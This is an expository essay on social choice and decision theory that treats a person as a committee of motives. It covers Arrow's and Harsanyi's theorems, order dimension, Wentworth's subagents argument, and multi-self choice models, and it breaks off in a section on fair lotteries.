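Nguyen then proves that every rule of this kind has a similar drawback. If no part's ranking contains ties, then for any three options, either the whole always follows the fixed part on at least one pair, so its ranking of that pair never changes, or a single other part decides all three pairs. Nguyen sees little reason to accept this for voters but finds it more reasonable for scientific theories, where simplicity could lower the ranking of the most complicated theories and accuracy could rank the others.

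A person could use a firm commitment in the same way. Nguyen mentions people whose religious beliefs are so central that they couldn't hold different preferences on certain matters without being different people. They could use these beliefs to sort options into broad classes, and other motives to choose within each class.

Hurley's argument works better for values than for appetites. Someone may prefer a steak to a salad before lunch and the salad afterwards, although the dishes are the same. We could treat eating a steak when hungry and eating it when full as different options, but then we would have to redescribe the options every time an appetite changed.

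Fixed rankings can also conflict as badly as changeable ones. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argued that Arrow's result doesn't apply to an engineer comparing designs by several criteria. They said nearly every engineering requirement calls for less of something, more of it, or closeness to a target, so preferences are commonly single-peaked. Gaertner (2018) replies in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* with an example of four designs, from the least powerful, P, through Q and R to the most powerful, S. From best to worst, the designs rank PQRS on low weight, RQSP on power for weight, and SPQR on low cost. Although each criterion is straightforward, majority rule across the three ranks P above Q, Q above S, and S above P.

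### When one motive always wins

A dictator in a state overrides other people, but one motive can rule a person's mind without anyone being wronged. Aanund Hylland pointed out that, if there is only one profile of preferences, a dictator may just be a part that was on the winning side every time.

Many people give some value absolute priority. For example, someone might refuse to break a promise no matter the reward, and consider comfort and money only when choosing among options that keep it. Okasha considers a similar case in science: an empiricist who always prefers the theory that fits the data better and uses simplicity only to break ties. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators.

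Okasha rejects making fit with the data a dictator, with other criteria used only to break ties, for two reasons. If there are several other criteria, it is unclear which should break ties first. More importantly, data contain errors, and a theory complicated enough to fit every data point will fit the errors too. Gaertner reports that Marcel Weber, by contrast, has argued for a dictator in theory choice, namely fruitfulness.

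Whether a ruling motive is harmless depends largely on how often it ranks options as tied. Promise-keeping may only separate the options that keep the promise from those that break it, which leaves plenty for the other motives to decide. If comfort ruled instead, a job that saved a minute a week would beat one that paid twice as much, and the other motives would hardly ever matter.

The ruling motive must also rank options as equal when it favors neither, rather than leave them unranked. Suppose duty ranks A above C but doesn't rank B against either. Comfort ranks C first, then B, then A, and it settles any pair that duty leaves unranked. The person then prefers A to C on duty, and C to B and B to A on comfort, which is a cycle. By Binder's first theorem, any other way of using comfort to fill duty's gaps also breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

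### Comparing one's own motives

Arrow left out strengths of preference because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. But a single person may know that she cares more about her evenings than about a small pay rise. Suppose the woman inherits some money. The part of her that cares about money still ranks C above A, but money now matters less to her, and she switches from C to A. None of her parts has changed its ranking, so no rule that uses only rankings could produce this switch.

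One simple way to add information is to let the parts grade the jobs.

| Part | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | excellent | acceptable | poor |
| Money | poor | excellent | acceptable |
| Standing | good | poor | excellent |

These grades give the same three rankings as before. But if the woman orders the jobs by their middle grade, A comes first with "good", while B and C tie on "acceptable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of parts is odd. In particular, her ranking of two jobs depends only on the grades those two jobs receive.

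However, the rule works only if "good" means the same for comfort as for standing. Morreau showed in a 2016 paper that if the parts can have very different thresholds for each grade, the grades contain no more information than the rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies again. Utilities carry more information than grades, but they too help only if we can compare them between parts.

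Okasha thinks richer information is also the best way for scientists to escape Arrow's theorem, and uses Bayesian inference as an example. Bayesians score a theory by multiplying its prior probability by the probability it gives to the evidence. Suppose one theory has a prior of 0.2 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.5, while its rival has a prior of 0.6 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.1. Each theory wins on one criterion, but the products are 0.10 and 0.06, so the first theory ranks higher. This works because both scores are probabilities, so their sizes are meaningful as well as their order.

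Jacob Stegenga objected that these scores only measure how good a theory is, whereas virtues such as simplicity are what make it good. He argued that in most interesting cases we can rank theories by such virtues but can't compare one virtue with another. Gaertner disagrees, and he and Nicolas Wüthrich have proposed that scientists use a common language to grade theories on every criterion.

The same dispute arises about a person's motives, and comparing them can be circular. If the woman can compare comfort with money only by asking herself which job she would take, the comparison relies on the overall preference it was supposed to explain. To avoid this, she needs a way to judge how much each motive matters before she ranks the jobs.

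### Which conditions apply to which composites

In engineering design, a composite agent can be a single engineer who judges designs by several criteria, or a team whose members are responsible for different features, such as safety or energy efficiency. Maarten Franssen held that Arrow's theorem applies to both. This seems right for the team but doubtful for the single engineer.

The members of a team can change their minds about the same designs, so unrestricted domain makes sense for them. Letting one member decide everything would waste what the others know, and members may not agree on whose preferences are stronger. Arrow's conditions are therefore all reasonable for a team, as they are for most households and committees, although independence is the most disputable.

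When an engineer has a fixed list of designs and measured criteria, each criterion's ranking of the designs is fixed, so unrestricted domain and independence across profiles aren't needed. The Pareto condition and the demand for an ordering still make sense. Letting one criterion dictate the overall ranking wouldn't be unjust, but it would usually be a bad idea. Unless neutrality is also required, Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent the engineer from ranking the designs. The difficulty is the one Kuhn described, that many rankings are acceptable and these conditions don't single one out.

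Many people have some commitments that never change and some appetites that do, so they need a rule that works for many profiles but not for every profile. Nguyen's result shows that such a rule can satisfy the Pareto condition and independence without a dictator if a fixed commitment settles some pairs of options. Someone whose motives all vary freely, and who can't compare their strengths, faces the same choice among Arrow's conditions as the team of engineers.

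## What patterns of choice can rational parts produce?

Arrow's theorem starts with the preferences of the parts, but an observer often sees only what the whole person, committee or market chooses. She wants to know whether parts with preference orderings could have produced those choices. The answer depends mostly on the rule she assumes the parts use to choose together.

### Majority voting can produce anything

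If a composite agent has a strict preference between every two options, then however irregular those preferences are, some group of voters with transitive rankings would produce exactly the same preferences by majority vote. McGarvey (1953) proved this in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*.

The proof builds the group two voters at a time. Suppose there are four options, A, B, C and D, and the composite prefers A to B. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and another ranks them D, C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, which gives A a two-vote lead over B, but they disagree about the other five pairs, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. If we add two such voters for each of the other five pairs, we have 12 voters, and every preference of the composite wins by seven votes to five. Without the two voters for a given pair, that pair would be tied. Brandt, Harrenstein and colleagues (2013),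 in *It Only Takes a Few*, use the same idea with fewer voters by letting two voters settle many pairs at once.

McGarvey's method uses n(n − 1) voters for n options, usually far more than necessary. It would use six voters to produce the woman's cycle over three jobs, although her three concerns are enough. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) cites proofs by Stearns and by Erdős and Moser that the number of voters required grows only in proportion to n/log n.

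That number still grows as options are added, so a fixed set of parts eventually can't produce every pattern. Going from 30 options to 31 multiplies the number of possible patterns by more than a billion, because the new option can win or lose against each of the other 30. It multiplies the rankings available to each part by only 31, and so the profiles available to five parts by about 29 million. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) uses this kind of count to show that a given number of voters cannot produce some patterns once there are enough options.

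For small groups, we know roughly how many options it takes before some patterns become impossible. Three voters can produce every pattern on seven options but not every pattern on eight. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan showed by computer in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) that five voters can produce every pattern on 12 options. There are patterns on 22 options that five voters can't produce. So if a woman with three concerns is comparing seven jobs or fewer, any strict preferences she reports, even cyclic ones, could have come from a majority vote among three concerns, each with a consistent ranking of the jobs.

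An observer who could see the votes would learn more. Each ranking supports at most two of the three steps in a cycle like the woman's, so the three majorities can't all be larger than two thirds. But nobody has found a way to count votes inside a person, as we can in a committee.

### When every part has a veto

Suppose the whole prefers one option to another exactly when every part does. Its preferences are then transitive, but it has no preference between two options when the parts disagree about them. Preferences of this kind form a strict partial order.

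Conversely, for any strict partial order, there is a set of parts whose unanimous preferences are exactly that order. If the order leaves X and Y unranked, we can extend it to one full ranking that puts X ahead and another that puts Y ahead. If we do this for every unranked pair and give each ranking to a part, the only preferences all the parts share are those in the original order.

The number of parts needed is the order's dimension, which Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller defined in 1941 as the smallest number of full rankings whose agreement reproduces the order. They also found a test for whether two parts are enough. The two parts must agree on every pair the order ranks and disagree on every pair it doesn't. As Brandt and colleagues restate the result, this is possible exactly when we can choose a direction for each unranked pair so that the chosen directions are themselves transitive.

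To compute the dimension in a simple case, suppose a diner prefers one pizza to another exactly when the first has all the second's toppings and at least one more. If the only toppings are pepperoni and mushroom, the only pair the diner doesn't rank is pepperoni alone and mushroom alone. A single ranking would have to put one of them ahead. Two rankings are enough if they order this pair in opposite ways and both match the diner's other preferences, so the dimension is two.

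With olives as a third topping, the dimension rises to three. The diner doesn't rank a pepperoni pizza (P) against one with mushroom and olives (MO), so some part must put P above MO. Similarly, some part must put M above PO, and some part must put O above PM. No part can do two of these jobs. A part that put P above MO and M above PO would rank P above MO, MO above M, M above PO and PO above P, which is a cycle. So there must be at least three parts, and three are enough if each puts its own topping first:

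| Part | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Pepperoni | PM, PO, P, MO, M, O |
| Mushroom | MO, PM, M, PO, O, P |
| Olive | PO, MO, O, PM, P, M |

All three parts prefer PM to P, but they disagree about how to rank PM and PO. The same argument works for longer menus. With ten toppings, there are 1,024 possible pizzas, including the plain one, and the diner's preferences over them have dimension ten.

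### An agent that keeps what it has

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, applied this mathematics to agents in *Why Subagents?* (2019). His example is an agent that prefers either a pepperoni or a mushroom pizza to a plain cheese one, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. It won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one.

Wentworth's agent is not indifferent between the two pizzas. An indifferent agent would freely swap either one for the other, and would trade its pepperoni for a mushroom pizza plus a dollar. Wentworth's agent refuses the free swap and may refuse the dollar too. No utility function over pizzas describes it, because if one pizza had higher utility, the agent would trade the other for it, and if the two were equal, it wouldn't mind which it had.

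Nobody can money-pump this agent by trading pizzas, even though many arguments for utility functions rest on the claim that agents without them can be led to lose money. Every swap the agent accepts gets it a pizza it prefers, and because its preferences contain no cycle, no series of such swaps can return it to the pizza it started with.

An agent that won't swap mushrooms for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushrooms acts exactly like a committee of two in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can block a swap. Wentworth uses order dimension to argue more generally that a committee whose members all have vetoes can stand in for any agent with consistent preferences. Here an agent prefers one option to another if some chain of acceptable swaps leads from the second to the first. That definition makes preference transitive automatically, so it sets aside agents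 that would swap C for B and B for A but refuse to swap C directly for A. Such an agent never trades in a circle either, but no committee that requires unanimity behaves like it, because members who all gain from both swaps must all gain from the direct one.

The committee's preferences also don't determine which of the two pizzas it picks when it starts with nothing. Both members would rather have either pizza than none, so the choice may depend on something like who speaks first. After that, the vetoes prevent a switch to the other pizza.

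Wentworth cares about this kind of agent because past events often affect present choices. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences conflict if we look only at the cities, but not if we count "New York, reached from Washington" and "New York, reached from Philadelphia" as separate states. The traveller can never swap one of those states for the other, so the pair can stay unranked. A committee with vetoes can then represent the preferences over the larger set of states.

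This step needs a limit on what counts as a separate state. If every state includes the agent's whole history, no state recurs, and no agent can have a cycle. The woman who paid $60 and ended up with job A again would count as consistent, because having A after three trades would be a different state from having A before any trades.

### Parts or rule?

Wentworth suggested that human behaviour is close to that of a committee of utility maximisers, and bet that a complete brain scan would reveal something more like several negotiating optimisers than a single one. He later argued that the members of such a committee would gain by giving up their vetoes. A more basic problem with inferring parts from the pizza agent's behaviour is that the veto explains nearly all of it.

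An agent made of the same pepperoni lover and mushroom lover behaves differently under other decision rules. If they take turns deciding, the agent swaps back and forth. If the pepperoni lover always decides, the agent trades mushroom for pepperoni and never trades back. Of the three rules, only the veto makes the agent keep whatever it has. A single diner with no sub-agents would also refuse the same swaps if she liked both toppings equally and strongly disliked changing her order.

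Some readers of *Why Subagents?* doubted that a mind would require its drives to be unanimous, since a majority or plurality could settle what gets its attention. One reply was that a few drives are strong enough to block a particular decision, and that those few resemble a committee whose members have vetoes. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how much power each drive has, which the theorem about partial orders doesn't address. The theorem guarantees only that every consistent agent can be modeled as a suitable committee, whether or not the agent contains one.

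### Adding lotteries

Choices between lotteries reveal more about the parts, because they depend on how much each part cares as well as on its ranking. Suppose comfort and money each have a veto and standing has no influence. On comfort's scale, job A is worth 1, B 0.75 and C 0. On money's scale, B is worth 1, C 0.5 and A 0. The two parts disagree about A and B, so the whole leaves them unranked.

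Suppose the choice is between B and a lottery over A and C. Money prefers B whatever the odds, and comfort prefers B as long as the chance of A is below three quarters. The whole therefore prefers B below that threshold, but above it comfort blocks the swap from the lottery to B. An observer could find comfort's utility for B by varying the odds and watching only the whole's choices.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires complete preferences, but it has a counterpart for agents whose preferences may be incomplete. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, credits it to Shapley and Baucells and to Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok. Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes. An agent's preferences then satisfy all the expected-utility conditions other than completeness if and only if they can be represented by a set of utility functions. This means the agent finds one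 lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. With infinitely many outcomes, those conditions don't always guarantee such a set.

Each utility function could represent a part, but it doesn't have to. Danan lists both multiple selves and uncertainty about one's tastes as possible sources of incomplete preferences, and the second needs only one self. Even if there are parts, we can't tell from the set how many there are. Suppose the woman also has a moderate part whose utility for every job is the average of comfort's and money's. The moderate part accepts every swap that comfort and money both accept, so it never casts the deciding veto. She could have a dozen such parts and her preferences over lotteries would be the same.

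In 2019, Kazuhiro Hara, Efe Ok and Gil Riella went further and dropped transitivity as well as completeness. Their theorem replaces the single committee with a collection of coalitions. The agent finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member of some coalition does. Majority voting among the woman's three concerns is a special case, in which the coalitions are comfort and money, comfort and standing, and money and standing. Her preferences then form the usual cycle but still satisfy lottery independence.

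Hara, Ok and Riella proved that coalitions can represent any preferences that satisfy lottery independence, provided that the agent finds every lottery at least as good as itself. The reason is simple when there are finitely many outcomes. Lottery independence implies that whether the agent accepts a swap depends only on how the swap shifts probability among the outcomes. Each kind of shift that the agent accepts can be given a coalition containing every utility function that doesn't object to it. That coalition won't unanimously accept any other kind of shift, so a list of these coalitions reproduces the agent's preferences exactly, although the list may have to be infinitely long.

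Expected-utility maximisers working through coalitions can produce preferences with cycles, gaps or both, but not preferences that violate lottery independence. In Allais's example, any coalition that accepts the safe option in one version must accept it in the other, because the versions differ only in tickets that pay the same under both options. If someone really prefers the safe option in the first version and the risky one in the second, no arrangement of this kind explains it, however many members it has. But the person might find the options unranked and simply pick one, in which case the choices wouldn't count against the theory.

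### Markets

In a market, the parts are households, and each decides what to buy and sell at the going prices instead of voting. The market's behaviour is the sum of those decisions. Economists describe this behaviour with excess demand, which is the amount of each good that households want to hold at given prices minus the amount they already own.

If households are ordinary utility maximisers, the market's excess demand has some regularities. It changes without jumps as prices change. Doubling every price leaves it unchanged, because only relative prices matter. And since each household can spend only what its goods are worth, the total value of the goods in excess demand equals the total value of the goods in excess supply.

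In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that these three properties are more or less the only ones that a market's excess demand must have. If we consider only prices that stay some distance above zero, any rule for excess demand with these properties is the sum of the excess demands of some set of well-behaved households, no more numerous than the goods. A market can therefore buy one bundle when another is affordable, and buy the second when the first is affordable, even though no single consumer with strict and stable preferences would do both.

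The result resembles McGarvey's and has similar limits. It shows that some set of households would produce a strange market, but not whether actual markets are strange. The theorist can choose both what the households want and what they own. William Gorman had shown in 1953 that if all households would spend an extra dollar in the same way, total demand behaves like that of one consumer. In 1996, Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed that if an economist knows each household's income as well as the prices and the total supply of goods, the data can contradict the hypothesis that households maximise utility. Information about the parts can thus restore some of the testable predictions that are lost when their demands are added up.

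Wentworth gives a different reason why markets don't have utility functions: their behaviour depends on who holds the wealth. Suppose half of a market's $200 million belongs to investors who buy only shares and half to investors who buy only bonds. If a good year pays the first group $20 million in dividends and prices then return to their old level, the market's demand for shares will rise from 50 to about 55 per cent of its wealth. An observer who saw only the prices would think the market's tastes had changed. Neither group would hand its wealth to the other, so in Wentworth's terms the market can't prefer one distribution of wealth to another, and keeps the one it has.

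### How many rankings explain a set of choices?

An observer may not know which rule the parts use. One minimal assumption is that some part decides each choice, and different parts may decide different choices. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) worked out how many rankings this requires.

For an agent that picks exactly one option from every set it could face, a single ranking explains all of its choices if and only if removing rejected options never changes the choice. This condition is called contraction consistency. When this condition fails, an observer looks for the shortest list of rankings such that, for every set, at least one ranking places the chosen option above the others in that set.

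For N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain the agent's choices. The proof starts with an option that the agent doesn't choose from the full set, called the reserve. Each other option gets a ranking that puts that option first and the reserve second. When the agent chooses something other than the reserve, that option's ranking explains the choice. When it chooses the reserve, some other option must be missing from the set, and the missing option's ranking puts the reserve above everything else that remains.

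We can apply the method to the woman who compares A with B by majority vote and then compares the winner with C. She chooses C from all three jobs, A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from A and C. With A as the reserve, the method gives the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B, which together explain every choice. But she has three concerns, and B, A, C isn't the ranking of any of them. The rankings of money (B, C, A) and standing (C, A, B) together also explain all of her choices, without the ranking of comfort. So the shortest explanation has two parts although she has three, and the observer can't tell which two rankings it should contain.

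A short list of rankings can still be informative when there are many options. Kalai and colleagues proved that, as the number of options N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings approaches zero. If two rankings explain an agent's choices among fifty options, that is very unlikely to be an accident. Their first example is a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. One ranking covers menus with frog's legs and another covers menus without them. The diner's choices make sense if frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen, though in that case the second ranking reflects information about the food rather than a second self.

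Other simple habits take implausibly many rankings to explain. Some people always order the second-cheapest wine. If the list has N wines, explaining this habit takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up, so a list of 16 wines needs four. Anyone who knows about wine can explain it with one, by supposing that the customer wants to save money but thinks the cheapest bottle is undrinkable. Kalai and colleagues call their method "context-free" because it uses no such knowledge.

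The method performs worst when an agent balances its motives. Suppose a voter lines up the candidates from left to right and always chooses the middle one. With 10,000 candidates, the method would need more than 9,400 rankings to explain the voter's choices. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a balance between two opposed motives would explain them better. Their method can't find those motives because it requires a single ranking to determine each choice.

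### Capping the number of selves

In a multi-self model, all the parts, or selves, contribute to every choice. Each self has a utility function, and an aggregator combines these functions into a decision, possibly in a way that depends on which options are available. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, found that this doesn't make the parts easier to identify. Even if the researcher knows exactly how the utilities combine, the model typically has no testable implications unless something limits the number of selves.

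Ambrus and Rozen measure irrationality by counting violations of contraction consistency, and show that the set of choice patterns a model is guaranteed to explain grows linearly with the number of selves. An earlier version of the paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), shows that if rescaling the utilities doesn't affect the outcome, then outside some exceptional cases, a model needs at most five selves ("reasons") for each violation ("mistake"). A theorist with no limit on the number of selves can therefore keep adding them to explain more violations, so no record of choices can refute the model.

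A model that limits the number of selves can fail, because some choices are impossible under, for example, a model with two selves and a specified way of combining them. This is why Ambrus and Rozen stress the value of reliable information about the number of selves. That information is often easy to get for households, which is one reason economists have been able to test models of household choice. We have no comparable way to count one person's motives. A psychologist could use other evidence, perhaps from brain activity or people's reports of their conflicts, but then that evidence would support the number, and the choices would only test whether the model works with it.

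Whether parts can produce a pattern of choice depends as much on the rule that combines their preferences as on the number of parts. If the parts vote by majority on each pair of jobs, the woman's choices among her three jobs require at least three parts, since two can't produce a cycle. If a single part decides each choice, and different parts can decide different choices, they require at least two. If she takes one job over another only when every part prefers it, no number of parts can produce her choices. An observer who knows only what she chose can reject the third rule, but can't decide between the first two without knowing something about how she reached her decisions.

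## What changes if the parts' preferences have strengths?

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the parts' rankings. If the parts are expected-utility maximisers, their preferences over lotteries also show the relative sizes of the gaps in their rankings. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that a whole made of such parts must combine their preferences by adding up their utilities if it meets two further conditions.

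### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi assumed that the whole and its parts all maximise expected utility using the same probabilities, and that the whole is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every part is. The whole's utility for any option must then be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities for it, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The result generally fails if the parts disagree about the probabilities.

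These assumptions allow negative weights. For example, a composite that always wanted the opposite of what its only part wanted would meet them. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) also states a stronger version, in which the composite finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every part does. Weights of zero or more are then always enough.

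To see why the utilities have to add up, suppose two adults are choosing among four towns. One cares only about having a garden, and the other cares only about having a railway station nearby. The first town offers both, the second only gardens, the third only a station, and the fourth neither. Each adult has utility 1 in a town that offers what they want and 0 otherwise.

The household could toss a coin between the first town and the fourth, or between the second and the third. Either way, each adult has an even chance of getting what they want, so both are indifferent between the two tosses, and the household must be too. If its utility for the fourth town is 0, its utility for the first town must equal the sum of its utilities for the second and third. The weight on the first adult is the household's utility for a town with only gardens, and the weight on the second is its utility for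 a town with only a station. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses a similar comparison, with fruit instead of towns, to derive the theorem with very little mathematics.

*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a short geometric proof of the theorem for any finite number of options. We can picture a utility function over four towns as an arrow in four-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each town. A move from one lottery to another is also an arrow. Its coordinates are the changes in each town's probability, so they sum to zero. An agent is indifferent to a move exactly when the move's arrow is at right angles to the agent's utility arrow.

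Suppose the whole's utility function is not a weighted sum of the parts' functions plus a constant. Then we can shift probability in a direction that is at right angles to every part's arrow but not to the whole's. If we start from a lottery that gives every option the same chance and make a small shift in that direction, every part is indifferent to the shift but the whole isn't, which contradicts Harsanyi's condition.

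The proof that the weights needn't be negative is similar. If no sum with weights of zero or more matches the whole's utility function, some shift leaves every part at least as well off but makes the whole worse off.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the whole has no concerns of its own. Hänni suggests that the theorem could apply to families, countries and people acting for their future selves, but doubts that it applies to the human mind, which may have preferences that it doesn't hold on behalf of any part.

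### The form without the weights

Suppose the woman's three concerns have the utilities in the first three rows of this table, which give the same rankings as before.

| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Money | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Standing | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Sum with standing doubled | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

With equal weights, the woman ranks the jobs B, A, C, and the cycle is gone. Her ranking now depends on more than how her parts order the jobs. If comfort's utility for B fell to 0.4, every part would still rank the jobs as before, but B's total would fall to 1.4 and A would come first. Arrow's independence condition forbids A and B from switching places when no part's ranking has changed. Harsanyi's theorem avoids Arrow's result because it concerns a single profile and places no condition on how the whole's ranking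 should change when the parts' preferences do.

Strengths of preference don't remove the difficulty if Arrow's other conditions stay in place. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, report claims by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler in 1977 and by Hylland in 1980 that Arrow's negative conclusion holds even when the parts have preferences over lotteries. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, thinks it was a mistake to require ethical rules to satisfy Arrow's independence condition. He blames the influence of logical positivism, a philosophy that dismissed claims nobody could verify.

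However, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights. If we measure standing on a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, standing's preferences stay the same, but the unweighted sum ranks the jobs C, A, B, the reverse of the earlier ranking. Other weights produce the remaining rankings. For example, weights of 3, 1 and 1 for comfort, money and standing give A, B, C, while weights of 1, 10 and 10 give C, B, A.

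In this example, the theorem only requires the woman to maximise expected utility. With weights of 30, 35 and 46, each of the three jobs has a weighted total of 53, and so does every lottery over them. If one lottery were better than another for some part and no worse for the rest, its total would be higher. So there is no such lottery, and any utility function over the three jobs is a weighted sum of her concerns. If there were a fourth job that all three parts ranked last, the theorem would require her to rank it last too.

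Even an observer who knew each part's utilities and the woman's preferences over every lottery couldn't work out the weights. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 represent the same preferences as weights of 31, 36 and 47, because switching to the second set raises every job's total by 53.

### Setting the weights

One way to set the weights is relative utilitarianism, which puts each part's preferences on a scale from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best, then adds up each option's scores. The table already uses this scale, so the rule ranks the jobs B, A, C.

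But suppose the ministry withdraws job C. Comfort and standing now each give A a 1 and B a 0, while money gives A a 0 and B a 1. A beats B by two points to one, although no part's preferences have changed. With only two options, relative utilitarianism is the same as majority voting, so comparing the jobs in pairs produces the woman's cycle again.

She could fix the scales once, over every job she might ever be offered, but then an imaginary job of unbearable drudgery would stretch comfort's scale and shrink the gaps between the real jobs on it. Giving each part's utilities the same variance has similar faults. It also reduces to majority voting when two options remain, and adding near-copies of a job to the list can change the weights. Both methods give a part that barely minds which job she takes as much influence as a part that finds one of the jobs intolerable.

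Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi study a condition that makes the weights consistent but doesn't determine what they are. Suppose every group of parts has a combined preference, and whenever two separate groups both find X at least as good as Y, so does the combined group. If at least one of the two strictly prefers X, the combined group must too. Then, if there are two lotteries of which all the parts strictly prefer the same one, and the parts' utilities are varied enough, each part has one weight that applies in every group it belongs to. For instance, if the woman gives comfort and money equal weight, and standing twice the weight of money, she must give standing twice the weight of comfort. She would need a fourth option to use this result, because her parts don't all agree about any two lotteries over the three jobs.

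Harsanyi had another argument for equal weights. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of taking anyone's place and acquiring that person's preferences. If this observer maximises expected utility, they would rank outcomes by the average of everyone's utilities.

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe several difficulties with this. The observer must compare people's lives as each person would see their own. Someone alive today may not know enough about Cleopatra's preferences to do that. It is also unclear who would be making the judgement if observers had to set aside all their own preferences. Prasanta Pattanaik pointed out that the result also depends on the observer's own attitude to risk, so different observers could reach different rankings. The observer can therefore give everyone equal weight only after putting their utilities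 on a common scale, which is the comparison the woman needs help with.

Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's first theorem involves comparisons between people. John Broome held that it presupposes them, while Richard Jeffrey thought we could derive them from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Jacob Nebel that both are wrong. On their account, the theorem adds up the whole's own valuations of what happens to each individual. Adding the individuals' goods directly would be like adding lengths to masses. Harsanyi himself thought a rational agent must act as if it made comparisons between people, even without enough facts to support them. The woman's choices could then commit her to an exchange rate between comfort and money without giving her any reason to think it is the right one.

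### Strength of feeling or dislike of risk

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem represent preferences over lotteries and may not measure well-being. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves distinguishes this objection from a second one, that the theorem yields only a weighted sum, and accepts the second.

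The first objection matters for composite agents because the utilities may not measure how much the parts care. Comfort's utility of 0.6 for job B means that it finds B exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C. B may be 60 per cent of the way from C to A in comfort. But it could be only 40 per cent of the way, and have a utility of 0.6 because comfort dislikes gambling. In that case, if the other parts' utilities do measure how much they care, adding up strengths of feeling would put A first, with 1.5 to B's 1.4. Adding up utilities would put B first because of comfort's attitude to gambles, even though none of the woman's three options is a gamble.

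This assumes we can measure strength of feeling without gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several ways to try. One is to ask whether exchanging C for B would be a greater improvement than exchanging B for A. Another is to count the smallest noticeable differences in pleasure between two outcomes, although this assumes every noticeable difference matters equally.

Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to maximise a weighted sum of utilities while refusing to admit that this was utilitarianism. Sen was content to rely on introspection to judge how large a gain was. Greaves, who calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", defends Harsanyi by suggesting that "well-being" had no settled numerical meaning before decision theory, so he was entitled to give it one.

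Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality, even without agreement about well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, and everyone's utility counts equally. Each person would rather have 5 units of well-being for certain than an even chance of 10 or nothing. The whole would also rather give two people 5 units each than one person 10 and the other nothing.

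Harsanyi's reply is enough if we only want to know whether a composite has preferences, because the whole's ranking is a weighted sum of these utilities whatever we call them. But it doesn't help someone who wants to give every part equal weight because all the parts care equally. That person needs a measure of how much each part cares, and a part's choices among gambles may not provide one.

### When the weights are only partly settled

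The woman may be unable to settle on one set of weights. Danan and colleagues extend Harsanyi's theorem to parts and wholes with incomplete preferences. They represent the preferences of each part, and of the whole, by a set of utility functions. Under a technical condition, each function in the whole's set is a weighted sum of functions, one from each part's set.

Suppose the woman has decided that comfort and money count equally, and that standing counts at least as much as either but no more than twice as much. At one end of that range she ranks the jobs B, A, C, and at the other C, A, B. Since the two rankings order every pair differently, she leaves all three jobs unranked.

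She can still rank some lotteries, though, such as job A against a coin toss between B and C. The two are equally good for standing, so its weight doesn't matter. Comfort gets 1 from A and 0.3 from the toss, while money gets 0 from A and 0.6 from the toss. Since comfort and money count equally, she prefers A by 0.1.

The fewer weights she rules out, the fewer lotteries she can rank. If she rules out none, she ranks one lottery above another only when no part objects, as in Wentworth's committee with vetoes. A whole can have complete preferences even when its parts don't, if it uses just one utility function from each part's set. Danan and colleagues point out that this choice makes the weights even harder to identify, because different functions with different weights can give the same total.

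### Fair lotteries

A whole that maximises a weighted sum never prefers a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this in 1967, and Segal gives a version of his example in *Randomization and Fairness*. Two patients need the same kidney, and each has utility 1 if they receive it and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, giving it to either patient totals 1. A coin toss also totals 1, because it gives each patient an expected utility of 0.5. The whole is therefore indifferent among the three options, but many people would prefer the toss because it gives both patients a chance.

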